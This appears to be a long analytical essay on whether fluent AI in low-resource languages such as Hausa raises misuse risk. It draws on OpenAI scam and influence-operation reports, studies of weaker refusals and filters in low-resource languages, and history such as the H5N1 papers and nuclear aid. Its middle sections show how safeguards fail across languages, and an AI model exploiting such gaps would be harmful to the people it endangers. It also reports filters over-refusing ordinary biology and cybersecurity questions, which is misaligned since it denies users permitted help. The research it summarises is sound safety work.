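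Koorimannil's case also shows a less obvious way translation can add offenders. Scam centres need workers, and AI lets a gang use people who share no language with the victims, or even with their own managers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men, in which ChatGPT translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that staff translated messages to one another in a network probably based around Poipet, on Cambodia's border with Thailand. The network's accounts also contained records of workers' debts and apparent references to detention and escape attempts. So translation may increase the number of people working in fraud, but the calculation does not describe those who are there against their will, because it starts from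 a person's intent.

Language was also seldom the only thing these gangs needed. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that networks in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria mostly fitted AI into methods they already used. One Nigerian operation asked how to reach wealthy people in Latin America through social media advertising, and how to hide its location. The fake dating service also depended heavily on targeted advertisements. A newcomer with a fluent model but no advertising budget, fake trading site or way to collect payments would be much less dangerous than an established gang.

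None of these cases clearly involves an offender who knew only a low-resource language and could not have committed fraud before. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because OpenAI sees only what happens on its own services, and its investigators are more likely to notice a large network that contacts people in many countries than one person who cheats a few strangers. In the Wrong Number case, one of the gang's text messages happened to reach an OpenAI investigator's phone. A Hausa-only speaker who had just begun to send English messages could easily go unnoticed.

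Influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion, depend even less on individual newcomers. The ones in recent reports were run by states or people working for them, and such organisations can hire linguists. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a Russian operation in Latin America that recruited local people to work for a fake research centre, apparently without telling them who was behind it. These employees seem to have written much of what the centre published. OpenAI's February report also describes a person linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and the person's later status reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without it.

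Fluent text, in Hausa or any other language, does not guarantee an audience either. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an elaborate operation, built around a fake "sovereignty" index, that seems to have reached relatively few people. In the February report, some AI-written posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none, and the main difference seemed to be how popular the posting accounts were.

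### Fraud in Japanese

Japanese is not a low-resource language, but it is a useful test of what happens when outsiders gain the ability to write a language, because foreign criminals used to write it badly. In Friday Digital's *AI-Driven Phishing Scams*, Makiko Morisawa of Japan's National Consumer Affairs Center says that unnatural Japanese once made phishing emails (like spearphishing, but sent to large numbers of people) easy to spot, and that the sentences now read much more naturally.

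The volume of such email has grown sharply. The Star's *Over 80 per cent of scam emails globally targeted Japan in May* (2025) reports figures from Proofpoint, which sells email security. Proofpoint counted 770 million scam emails worldwide in May 2025. It could analyse the sender data of 240 million, and 81.4% of those targeted Japanese speakers. Monthly totals were between 100 million and 200 million before 2025, then passed 500 million.

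According to Proofpoint, the volume of emails aimed at Japan began to climb sharply around February 2022, nine months before the release of ChatGPT. Generative AI, which Proofpoint's Yukimi Sota credits with breaking the language barrier, could plausibly explain the jump in 2025 but cannot explain how the rise began. Most of the emails came from one cybercrime program that uses Chinese, and the number plunged during the Lunar New Year holiday, which suggests Chinese-speaking operators with an established tool. Better Japanese would make that tool more effective for the same people who already use it.

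Police figures also show rising losses, but not the cause. MLex's *Japan ransomware cases, internet-enabled fraud losses hit records* (2026) reports that losses from internet-enabled fraud rose 45% from a year earlier, to 176 billion yen (about 1.1 billion dollars), in the first half of 2026. Of the servers that police identified as sources of phishing email, 45% were in China and 14% in Japan, although a server's location is only a rough guide to where its user lives. China Daily's *Record $65 million lost in online banking fraud in Japan in 2025* (2026) reports that companies' losses from fraudulent online transfers more than quadrupled in 2025. Some of the increase may have little to do with foreigners or with writing. *Fake Police Scams Double in Japan as Financial Losses from Fraud Soar* reports that losses from specialised fraud, a separate police category, rose 98% in 2025, while cases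 rose 32%. Cases in which swindlers posed as police officers more than doubled.

A count of emails also exaggerates the danger to any one person. Brad Duncan, a security researcher who is not Japanese, has received Japanese phishing messages for at least a year, probably because his address is on a list. In *Japanese-Language Phishing Emails* (2026), Duncan writes that his spam filters easily catch all of them, although the messages could still fool Japanese speakers whose filters are poor. The messages impersonate different companies, but their web links follow the same pattern, which a filter can recognise however natural the Japanese is.

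Speakers of Hausa or Kinyarwanda may soon lose the protection Japanese speakers had when outsiders wrote Japanese badly. They are less attractive targets for scammers because most have far less money to steal, but the Wrong Number network pursued Kinyarwanda speakers anyway. They may also have weaker filters and fewer official warnings in their own language. A fluent model can also help them identify scams. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others used it to run them. The estimate compares uses rather than harm, and a single scam message can go to thousands of people. OpenAI did not break the estimate down by language, so it is unclear whether Kinyarwanda speakers get comparable protection.

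## Whether safeguards work in the added languages

Anyone who wants to misuse a newly fluent model still has to get past its safeguards. Developers built most of those safeguards in English, so a model may learn to explain chemistry in Yoruba without learning to refuse dangerous chemistry questions in Yoruba. It is hard to say how often this happens, because studies disagree about which languages have the weakest safeguards, and a model that writes Yoruba badly can seem safer than it is.

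### Why refusal can lag behind knowledge

A model gains most of its knowledge before developers teach it to refuse harmful requests, and they teach refusal with far fewer examples. *Same violence, different answer* (2026), a study of how models respond to coercive control of women, explains that models tend to process other languages through something close to English. The more they do this, the more their English safety training carries over. Inside the model, a request in a low-resource language may not resemble its English equivalent closely enough to trigger a refusal.

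A model that fails to refuse a harmful request in a low-resource language may still detect that the request is harmful. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three small open-weight models in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten languages with plenty of text, but only 43.9% in six low-resource languages, including Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba.

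Aziz and colleagues then compared the models' internal activity on harmful and harmless requests in the ten languages with plenty of text, and turned the difference into a scale of harmfulness. The scale still separated harmful from harmless requests in the low-resource languages, but the harmful ones scored lower. In an invented example, a model refuses any request that scores above 10. Harmful requests score about 14 in English and 9 in Yoruba, while harmless ones score 4 and 1. The model answers both kinds of request in Yoruba because both score below 10, even though their scores are well apart.

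Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They measured how much of the internal signal for a harmful English request also appears when the request is in Twi (spoken in Ghana), Hausa, Amharic or Swahili. For most combinations of model and language it was under 10%, although one model kept about 27% in Swahili. The two results are compatible, because a faint signal can still be stronger for harmful requests than for harmless ones. Oppong and colleagues examined only the models' internal activity, so their figures do not show how often the models would have answered.

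Adding a language can also weaken refusals by accident. Shin and Hwang trained Llama 3.1 on ordinary instructions in Korean, Bengali, Swahili or Telugu, and the model's average rate of unsafe answers in those languages rose from 46.0% to 53.9% (*Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, 2026). A university group that adapts an open-weight model for its own language could make it less safe even if the training data contains nothing harmful.

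### How large the gap is

The joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute found only a modest gap. The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*). The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to make a model ignore its rules, but there was no category for chemical or biological weapons.

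Human graders accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Every language scored within about 10–15% of English, and several scored better than English on privacy. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories, so a Swahili speaker's protection may depend more on which model they use than on the language. Most results came from a single run with few graders. Answers also had to be relevant to be accepted, so some of the rejected ones may have been useless rather than dangerous.

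An AI model also graded the answers, and it disagreed with the human graders more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages. The rate was 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In the most common kind of disagreement, the AI grader accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. Disagreement on this scale is as large as the gap between languages that the exercise was meant to measure, so a test with only automated grading could show a false gap or hide a real one. When Shin and Hwang had two automated graders mark the same Swahili answers from Llama 3.1, one rated 55.9% of them unsafe and the other 14.7%.

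Some commercial models are more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages, the reverse of the expected pattern. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 61 configurations of models from five companies in ten languages and collected 1.9 million answers. A configuration is a model at one setting for how much its answers vary. Twenty-two configurations were more vulnerable in English, but they represent only a handful of models. They consist of all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Anthropic's five.

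Models could also give harmless answers in low-resource languages because they fail to understand them. Zhang, Patel and colleagues checked this for Grok and found incomprehension in only 2.2% of cases, too few to explain the result. On a second set of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations were again weakest in English. These included fewer from Grok than before and eight from OpenAI.

To separate the possible causes, they modelled the chance of a safe answer as

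P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

In the first bracket, θ is how safely the model behaves in general, and δ adjusts that for a particular language. In the second, β is the request's difficulty in English, γ is the extra difficulty of the language as a whole, and τ is the extra difficulty of that one request in that language. The number α sets how sharply a request separates safer models from less safe ones, and σ converts the total into a probability.

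The term τ measures how much harder a request is to handle safely in a given language than in English, after allowing for the language's general difficulty. By this measure, 44% of requests were harder in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17–27% in the other seven languages. The worst cases were disproportionately about physical subjects such as theft and weapons. A model can therefore be safer in Swahili than in English overall and still be weaker on some of the requests that matter most. Bad translation caused a few extreme results (one prompt about hot-wiring a car had become a question about warming it up), but it explained only about 1% of the variation in τ.

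Much of the apparent conflict with the studies of African languages comes from the choice of models. Aziz and colleagues and Oppong and colleagues tested open-weight models with fewer than ten billion parameters. Zhang, Patel and colleagues tested only commercial models, and Swahili was their only African language. Size and ownership do not explain all the differences, though, and a model's English results are a poor guide to its safety in other languages. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested larger open-weight models with prompts in up to 60 languages. One version of Olmo gave unsafe answers to none of the original English prompts and 13.7% of the translations, while Llama 3.3's rate fell from 13.0% in English to 5.3% in translation.

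### When a poor answer looks like a refusal

Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) use the term "incidental non-assistance" in *AFRIGUARD* for cases where a model fails to help with a dangerous request only because its answer is too poor to use. They wrote safe and unsafe prompts based on life in particular African countries, had native speakers check them, and tested models in ten African languages and English. An AI judge scored both the safety and the language quality of each answer out of 100.

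| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The judge was another OpenAI model, which may have favoured GPT-5.6 Luna. Even so, the table is good evidence that a model can be fluent in African languages and nearly as safe in them as in English. A simple count of harmful answers would be misleading, because Llama 3.1 wrote so badly in these languages that many of its answers could not have helped anyone.

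Suppose an old model receives 100 dangerous requests in Hausa. It refuses 30, gives useless answers to 50 and gives harmful help with 20. Its successor is fluent but has had no further safety training in Hausa. It also refuses 30, but gives only five useless answers and harmful help with 65. Harmful answers more than triple with no change in refusals. The old model also failed to refuse 70 requests, but its poor Hausa made most of its answers useless.

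In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) found a similar contrast between weak and strong models. They tested models that could fetch a web page before answering, and measured how often the answers were harmful when a model did fetch one. In four small open-weight models, the average share of harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in four lower-resource languages. In four commercial models from 2025, it rose from 46.5% to 60.7%. Nawal and colleagues also audited harmless answers that the small models gave in Chinese and Hindi. Automated graders classed only 40.0% as real refusals, and another 51.5% as citing language difficulties or failing to do the task.

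A developer who sees few harmful answers in a language should check how many of the model's responses were refusals before concluding that the safeguards work in that language. The developer should repeat the check whenever the model becomes more fluent.

### The model and the product

Most of these results describe models, not the finished products that people use, and the two can differ greatly. In September 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of protection. Anthropic also found that the standing safety instructions in its own app helped another model, Claude Opus 5, handle harmful requests better than it did through the developer interface without them.

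Filters can also change a product far more than refusal training does. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by the company Vals AI. Those were ordinary benchmark questions, so the filters severely limited legitimate use. The tests do not show whether the same filters would recognise a biology question in Hausa.

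When both the model and the filter are weaker in a language, their weaknesses multiply. Suppose a model fails to refuse 5% of dangerous requests in English and 20% in Hausa, and a filter misses 10% in English and 50% in Hausa. If the two kinds of failure are independent, 0.5% of dangerous requests get through in English and 10% in Hausa. The Hausa rate is twenty times as high because the model fails four times as often and the filter five times as often.

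Testing only the model would miss most of that difference, but testing only the product would not show which part to repair, or what would happen if someone used the model without the filter, as people can with an open-weight model.

### Training and filters in more languages

Safety training in English alone has uneven effects in other languages. Shin and Hwang trained two models on about 2,000 English safety examples. The average rate of unsafe answers in the four other languages fell from 46.0% to 24.2% for Llama 3.1 but hardly changed for Alibaba's Qwen3.

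Training in many languages works more reliably. Neuwinger and colleagues trained models on examples in 44 languages that paired harmful requests with refusals and similar harmless requests with helpful answers. They then trained each model to prefer the better of its own answers. The table gives their results, as percentages, on a multilingual test of models that had already had general instruction training.

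| Model | Unsafe answers, before | Unsafe answers, after both stages | Harmless requests refused, before | After first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 | 1.4 | 10.3 | 13.4 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 14.1 | 5.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 28.4 | 19.8 |

Unsafe answers fell sharply in all three models. The first stage also made them refuse more harmless requests, and the second stage mostly reversed this in Llama and Apertus. Olmo still refused about one harmless request in five. The true rate of wrongful refusals is probably lower, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked. Llama's score on a mathematics test also fell, from 84.0% to 68.5%. Neuwinger and colleagues think the quality of the general instructions they mixed in may partly explain the drop.

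Languages that were not in the training data improved almost as much as those that were. If that holds for languages with very little text, developers will not need a full set of safety examples in every language they support. Aziz and colleagues tried a method that needs much less data, adjusting the model's threshold for refusal using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the new language. In low-resource languages, this widened the gap between their models' refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from about 34 percentage points to 54.5. That is a useful gain from so few examples, but still far from the ideal gap of 100 points.

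Ready-made filters do badly in African languages. Azime and colleagues found that nearly half of those they tested scored 53.1% or less at sorting prompts into safe and unsafe. About half the prompts were unsafe, so guessing would do almost as well. Some filters mostly missed harmful prompts, and others mostly flagged harmless ones. Azime and colleagues also trained a small filter on African examples, and it was competitive with models up to 30 times its size, so the main shortage seems to be suitable data, not computing power.

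Translating text into English before filtering it may work better than Lucas and colleagues expected when they rejected the idea. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies, one of which found that this method detected toxic language better than multilingual filters did in most low-resource languages. The method may work even better on technical questions about weapons, which lose less in translation than insults do, but the study did not test this.

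### New users and existing users

Weak safeguards in a new language affect existing and newly enabled users differently. Suppose a model's safeguards fail for 5% of dangerous requests in English and 20% in the new language. Switching languages raises the chance that a dangerous request succeeds by at most 15 percentage points for someone who could already use the model in English, but from zero to 20% for someone who couldn't use it before.

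Each newly enabled person adds more risk than an existing user who switches languages, but there are far fewer newly enabled people. At the invented rates used earlier, 1.5 billion English speakers include about 15 people with both the intent and the training for a serious attack. Among 100 million newly served speakers of another language, there would be between 0.1 and 0.6 such people who had been held back by language. If all 15 English speakers switched to the added language, its weaker safeguards would let an average of 2.25 more of them get help. The newly served speakers would add between 0.02 and 0.12 people who get help. Even if only one in ten of the 15 English speakers switched, existing users would still account for most of the extra risk.

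Changing the rates of intent and training would not affect the comparison, because this calculation applies them equally to both groups, but changing the failure rates would. If a model's safeguards fail at least as often in English as in the new language, as Zhang, Patel and colleagues found for some models, existing users gain nothing by switching languages, and any added misuse comes from new users.

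If the developer cut the failure rate in the new language to 5%, the same as in English, existing users would add nothing, and the contribution from new users would fall by three-quarters, to between 0.005 and 0.03. On these numbers, weak safeguards in Hausa or Yoruba are a strong reason to improve the safeguards but a much weaker reason to withhold the language.

The new users most affected by weak safeguards are people with no harmful intent. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites a 2024 study in which harmful output was about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in major ones, even when users weren't seeking it. The review by Lemofouet and colleagues reports that Hausa users got model output describing toxic local products as safe for people.

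## Lessons from earlier disputes over dual-use knowledge

Scientists and governments have argued since 1945 about whether to share knowledge that can also be used to make weapons. The record is mixed, but it gives a rough check on fears about AI. No publicly known attack has drawn on the bird flu papers that caused an outcry in 2011. Countries that received foreign help with civil nuclear technology seem to have been more likely to seek nuclear weapons, though researchers disagree about which kinds of help matter. In the 1980s, Iraq bought ingredients for chemical weapons through ordinary trade and used the weapons in war. The Soviet Union translated the official American account of the atomic bomb project and tested a bomb three years later, but would almost certainly have built one without the translation.

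### The bird flu papers of 2011

In 2011 two teams, one led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and one by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on the H5N1 bird flu virus to the journals Science and Nature. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. The teams had made versions that could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people.

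The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, reviewed both drafts. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, a 2024 account of the affair, reports that the board voted unanimously in December against publishing either paper in full. Its members thought the likely benefits, such as better vaccines and earlier warning of dangerous mutations in birds, did not justify the security risk. They advised the journals to leave out the details needed to repeat the work. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out that the board had no legal power over publication.

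According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, the board's chair said that people with a legitimate need should still get the details, and that the United States did not mean to dominate a global issue. CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) reported that the government said it was working on a way to send those people the full papers.

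Countries where the virus was circulating had their own claim to the results. Indonesia had stopped sending H5N1 samples abroad in 2007 because foreign companies could turn them into vaccines that most Indonesians could not afford. After years of negotiation, World Health Organization (WHO) member states agreed in 2011 on a framework that ties the sharing of flu viruses to a share in the benefits. *Navigating the policy landscape*, a 2026 review, explains that an organisation outside WHO's laboratory network must sign a binding contract with WHO before receiving samples. The contracts cover physical samples, and the framework deals with genetic sequence data separately. A country that had supplied viruses therefore had a strong moral claim to learn what researchers found in them, but probably a weaker contractual one.

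Redaction threatened this bargain within months of the agreement. In effect, officials in Washington would have decided which Indonesian or Vietnamese scientists could read about a virus that was killing people in their own countries. On 30 December 2011, WHO said it was concerned that the new research could undermine the framework. Its statement is included in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013).

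After a meeting at WHO's headquarters in Geneva in February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication in a letter. The US government then asked the board to review revised versions of the papers, which gave more detail on how easily the altered viruses spread. According to Collins (2012), in *NIH Statement*, the board met again on 29 and 30 March and changed its advice. Its members agreed unanimously to publish one paper and voted 12 to 6 to publish the other. Both appeared in full within three months.

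*One Study, Two Paths* gives two reasons for the reversal. The board had come to think the research was less dangerous than it first seemed, and the government had failed to find a way to share the details selectively. Ken Berns, a member of the board, said there was no good international mechanism for sending them to the people who needed them, and "no agency was willing to take it on". Fairness to the affected countries was one pressure among several, and the board might have kept its original advice if selective sharing had worked.

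The absence of an attack since the papers came out in 2012 is weak evidence that publication was safe. If the papers had added a 1% chance of an attack each year, the chance of no attack in 14 years would still be 0.99^14, or about 87%. Few people could have used the papers anyway, because the work requires a specialised laboratory and years of training.

The board's first advice would have removed a few passages from two papers and left the rest. Leaving Hausa out of an AI model would be a far broader restriction, because it would remove help with crops and prescriptions along with anything dangerous. A model that answers in Hausa but refuses a small number of dangerous requests in every language would be closer to redaction.

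Selective sharing would be difficult with AI too. The government had to identify perhaps a few hundred flu specialists with a legitimate need, and could not find an agency to do it. Nobody could vet tens of millions of Hausa speakers before letting them use a chatbot. Vetting the few scientists who need help with the most dangerous topics would be much easier, but somebody would still have to decide who in Kano or Niamey qualifies.

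Reviewing papers one at a time was also possible only because alarming ones were rare. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, from 2014, treats H5N1 research as an exceptional case and asks why reviewers had flagged so little other research. A chatbot may produce millions of answers in a day, too many for any committee to read.

### American rules on risky research today

After the H5N1 dispute, American oversight focused more on proposed experiments than on finished papers. The US government issued policies in 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 on which risky experiments it would fund and under what conditions. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for research that might make a pathogen more dangerous and to write stricter rules. The resulting *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced all four earlier policies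 on 20 July.

The new policy bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society by producing any of seven kinds of outcome, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily or resists treatment. An independent review body must examine any project that might produce one of these outcomes before the government can fund it. The earlier rules relied partly on lists of pathogens, but the new policy covers any biological agent. Scientists must declare in writing whether the policy covers their work, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative declarations. A scientist or university that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

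Agencies had until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The 2025 suspension continues until the agencies' guidance and the review system are in place.

Even some scientists who wanted tighter rules think the wording of the new U.S. rules on risky pathogen research is too vague, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). One of them, the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, says in 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that the policy could be too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks it will discourage all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology also objected. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’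 gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the United States should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

Tuberculosis research shows the harm a broad rule can do. About half of the 40 projects that American agencies suspended in 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Most of the people it kills live in poorer countries and had no say in the decision.

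The policy treats computer work much more leniently than laboratory work. Scientists may still use federal money to design new biological agents on a computer, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on a list of security concerns. The funding ban applies once they propose to make a dangerous agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the White House chose to set up a group to monitor AI in biology instead of imposing a funding ban. The stricter control on physical work fits the evidence from uplift trials, in which AI helped much more with written tasks than with laboratory work.

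Little else in the policy helps with decisions about AI in Hausa. The policy works because scientists apply for public money, sign declarations and have careers to lose, none of which applies to someone typing questions into a chatbot. It also does not directly ban privately funded research in the United States, which would require a new law. The suspended tuberculosis projects are still a useful warning for filter designers, because a filter that blocks most Hausa questions about infection would mainly stop patients and nurses.

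### Civil nuclear help

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the best-known attempt to combine fair access with control. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, Article IV guarantees their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and countries with nuclear weapons promise to negotiate disarmament. The idea goes back to Atoms for Peace, a programme US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed in 1953. Experts knew from the beginning that generating electricity and making bombs required much of the same technology.

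*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) tested whether peaceful nuclear assistance had helped spread nuclear weapons, using more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received assistance were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced a security threat. The pattern held even for assistance that sounds harmless, such as training scientists, and Fuhrmann argues that no form of nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

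Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found something similar in 2014 for technical aid from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which also carries out the treaty's inspections. Countries that received its aid on the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes making and reprocessing reactor fuel, were more likely to pursue weapons. In both cases, an existing interest in weapons could partly explain the aid, because a government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for civil help.

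Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, disputes the link between nuclear power and weapons proliferation. He counted how often countries with and without power reactors began to pursue nuclear weapons between 1954 and 2000, treating each country in each year as one observation.

| What counts as an energy programme | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme, without one | With one | Observations with one |
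|---|---|---|---|
| A power reactor in operation | 0.25% | 0.17% | 592 |
| A power reactor in operation or under construction | 0.20% | 0.51% | 780 |

The second row seems to give the fear only weak support. The chance more than doubles, but 0.51% of 780 is only four weapons programmes. One was Iran's, which began while war had halted work on the country's reactor. Countries that build reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which makes a bomb easier to build whether or not they have nuclear power. When Miller allowed for wealth and industry, countries with an energy programme had 1.4 times the odds of seeking weapons, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by 7.24.

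Even an odds ratio of 1.4 would matter to someone who thinks one more nuclear-armed country would be a disaster. If a country without reactors had a 0.20% chance of starting a weapons programme each year, reactors would raise it to 0.28%. Over 20 years, the chance would rise from 3.9% to 5.5%. Miller admits that the small number of cases limits what the statistics can detect, but seven of his nine estimates point to a lower risk with reactors, which is hard to reconcile with a large increase.

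Miller also checked whether countries that sought weapons were more likely to get them if they had an energy programme. Four of the nine with a programme got weapons, compared with three of the eight without one. This comparison depends heavily on whether North Korea, where a foreign consortium briefly began building power reactors, counts as having had a programme. If it does, the rates become five out of ten and two out of seven. The safest conclusion is that most countries with nuclear power never seek weapons. Miller lists 28 such countries, including Japan, Finland and Ukraine.

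Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right, because they measured different things. Fuhrmann included agreements on research and training, and more than 20 of the countries in his data signed agreements about nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Miller looked only at power reactors. He did not test whether nuclear knowledge in general is linked to weapons, and thought such a test would be nearly circular, since nobody can build a bomb without some nuclear knowledge. An AI model provides explanations, so Fuhrmann's less reassuring finding about training scientists is the closer comparison.

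Hymans (2011) doubts that more help means more capacity, arguing that civil nuclear cooperation may often hamper a developing country's progress towards a nuclear weapon.

Miller argues that the link is weak because energy programmes make a country easier to watch and to punish. Reactors are large and come from foreign companies, and inspectors visit them. When he wrote, 31 countries ran nuclear power plants but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, so most of the others had something to lose if suppliers cut them off. In 1978 the United States began to require inspections of all a customer's nuclear facilities as a condition of export, and the main group of supplier countries adopted the same rule in 1992. People who worried about proliferation built these restraints, so Miller calls their fear at least partly a "self-defeating prophecy".

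The nuclear record is hard to use as reassurance about AI, because a low rate of misuse under inspections and conditional supply does not show that the same access to nuclear technology would have been safe without those controls. The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2026) judges that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have been relatively successful, but sees new reasons to doubt that this will last.

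The restraints used on nuclear technology would hardly work on language models. Inspectors can visit the nuclear sites of a few dozen governments, but nobody has identified the millions of people a fluent model reaches. A government that loses its fuel supply may lose much of its electricity, whereas someone who loses a chatbot account can open another or download an open-weight model. Governments can also do far more than individuals with the same knowledge, because they have engineers, money and decades to spend.

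In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable nuclear weapons programme in Iraq and thought that one would depend on a foreign reactor. Iraq instead developed uranium enrichment in secret, without a power reactor, and was probably only a few years from a basic weapon when the 1991 Gulf War ended the programme. A company that searched only its new Hausa accounts for dangerous users could also be looking in the wrong place, because a capable group would more likely be working in English.

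### Article X and the Australia Group

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, contains a similar promise in Article X, which commits members to exchange equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful uses of biology, and to apply the treaty without hampering members' development. Many developing countries came to read this as a duty to give active help. But the convention has no inspectorate and no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which both provides nuclear aid and checks how countries use it.

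In 1984 a United Nations team confirmed that Iraq was using mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran. Iraq had bought some of the ingredients legally from commercial suppliers (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Fact Sheet*, 2023). Several governments restricted exports of those chemicals, but Iraq could turn to suppliers in countries that had not. The Australia Group, an informal association of exporting countries, was founded in 1985 to coordinate the controls. It now has 42 member countries and the European Union, and its members still decide on each export licence for themselves (Australia Group, 2026).

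Brockmann (2025) says in *The Australia Group at 40* that the Group's lists have become the de facto international standard for such exports, including for countries that had no part in writing them. This is the main source of resentment. During negotiations to strengthen the convention in the 1990s, most governments accepted that export controls helped prevent weapons, but some thought the Group's controls discriminated against developing countries. The Group's secretariat replies, in the WTO's *International export regulations and controls*, that its work does not hinder legitimate trade and gives exporters the confidence to sell. Sharma (2025) analysed what countries of the Global South told a recent working group on the convention and found that Article X was still one of their two main points of contention.

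Either side would have trouble proving its case. Officials can count the licences they refuse, but not the orders that laboratories never place because they expect a refusal or a long delay, or the weapons that governments gave up on because they could not buy the ingredients. Iraq's purchases are good evidence that unrestricted trade in dual-use goods can lead to terrible harm, but Iraq was a state at war and had its own chemical industry. Export controls also do not cover goods that people buy at home. Aum Shinrikyo made its sarin in Japan, a member of the Australia Group.

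Export controls apply to things that someone has to make, ship and replace. An official can stop a particular shipment to a particular buyer, but nobody can do the same with an explanation that people can copy for free and translate with a phone. Because materials are often the harder part of an attack, controls on them remain useful whatever language an attacker speaks, and they don't restrict anyone's access to chatbots.

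The Australia Group's origin is more relevant to AI companies. Export controls by a few governments achieved little while others kept selling, and one company withholding support for Hausa would also achieve little if its competitors still offered it. Coordination would make the restriction more effective but also more unfair, because Hausa speakers would have no alternative. The Australia Group at least publishes its lists, so countries can see what they are objecting to, whereas speakers of a language wouldn't have that information if companies quietly agreed not to support it.

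### The Smyth Report in Russian

The Smyth Report is the closest of these cases to the question of language. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project, asked the physicist Henry Smyth to write an official account of it, formally titled *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*. The US government published the report on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, according to the Nuclear Museum. Its purpose was partly democratic. Smyth wrote in the preface that it was for scientists and engineers who could explain the new weapon to their fellow citizens. He said it was neither an official history nor a technical treatise for experts, and that secrecy had forced him to leave out many developments.

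Readers therefore got the general physics, the history of the project and an outline of how it had produced material for the bombs, but no instructions for building one. Critics at the time objected that the outline was the valuable part, because a capable team that knew which approaches had worked could discover the details itself.

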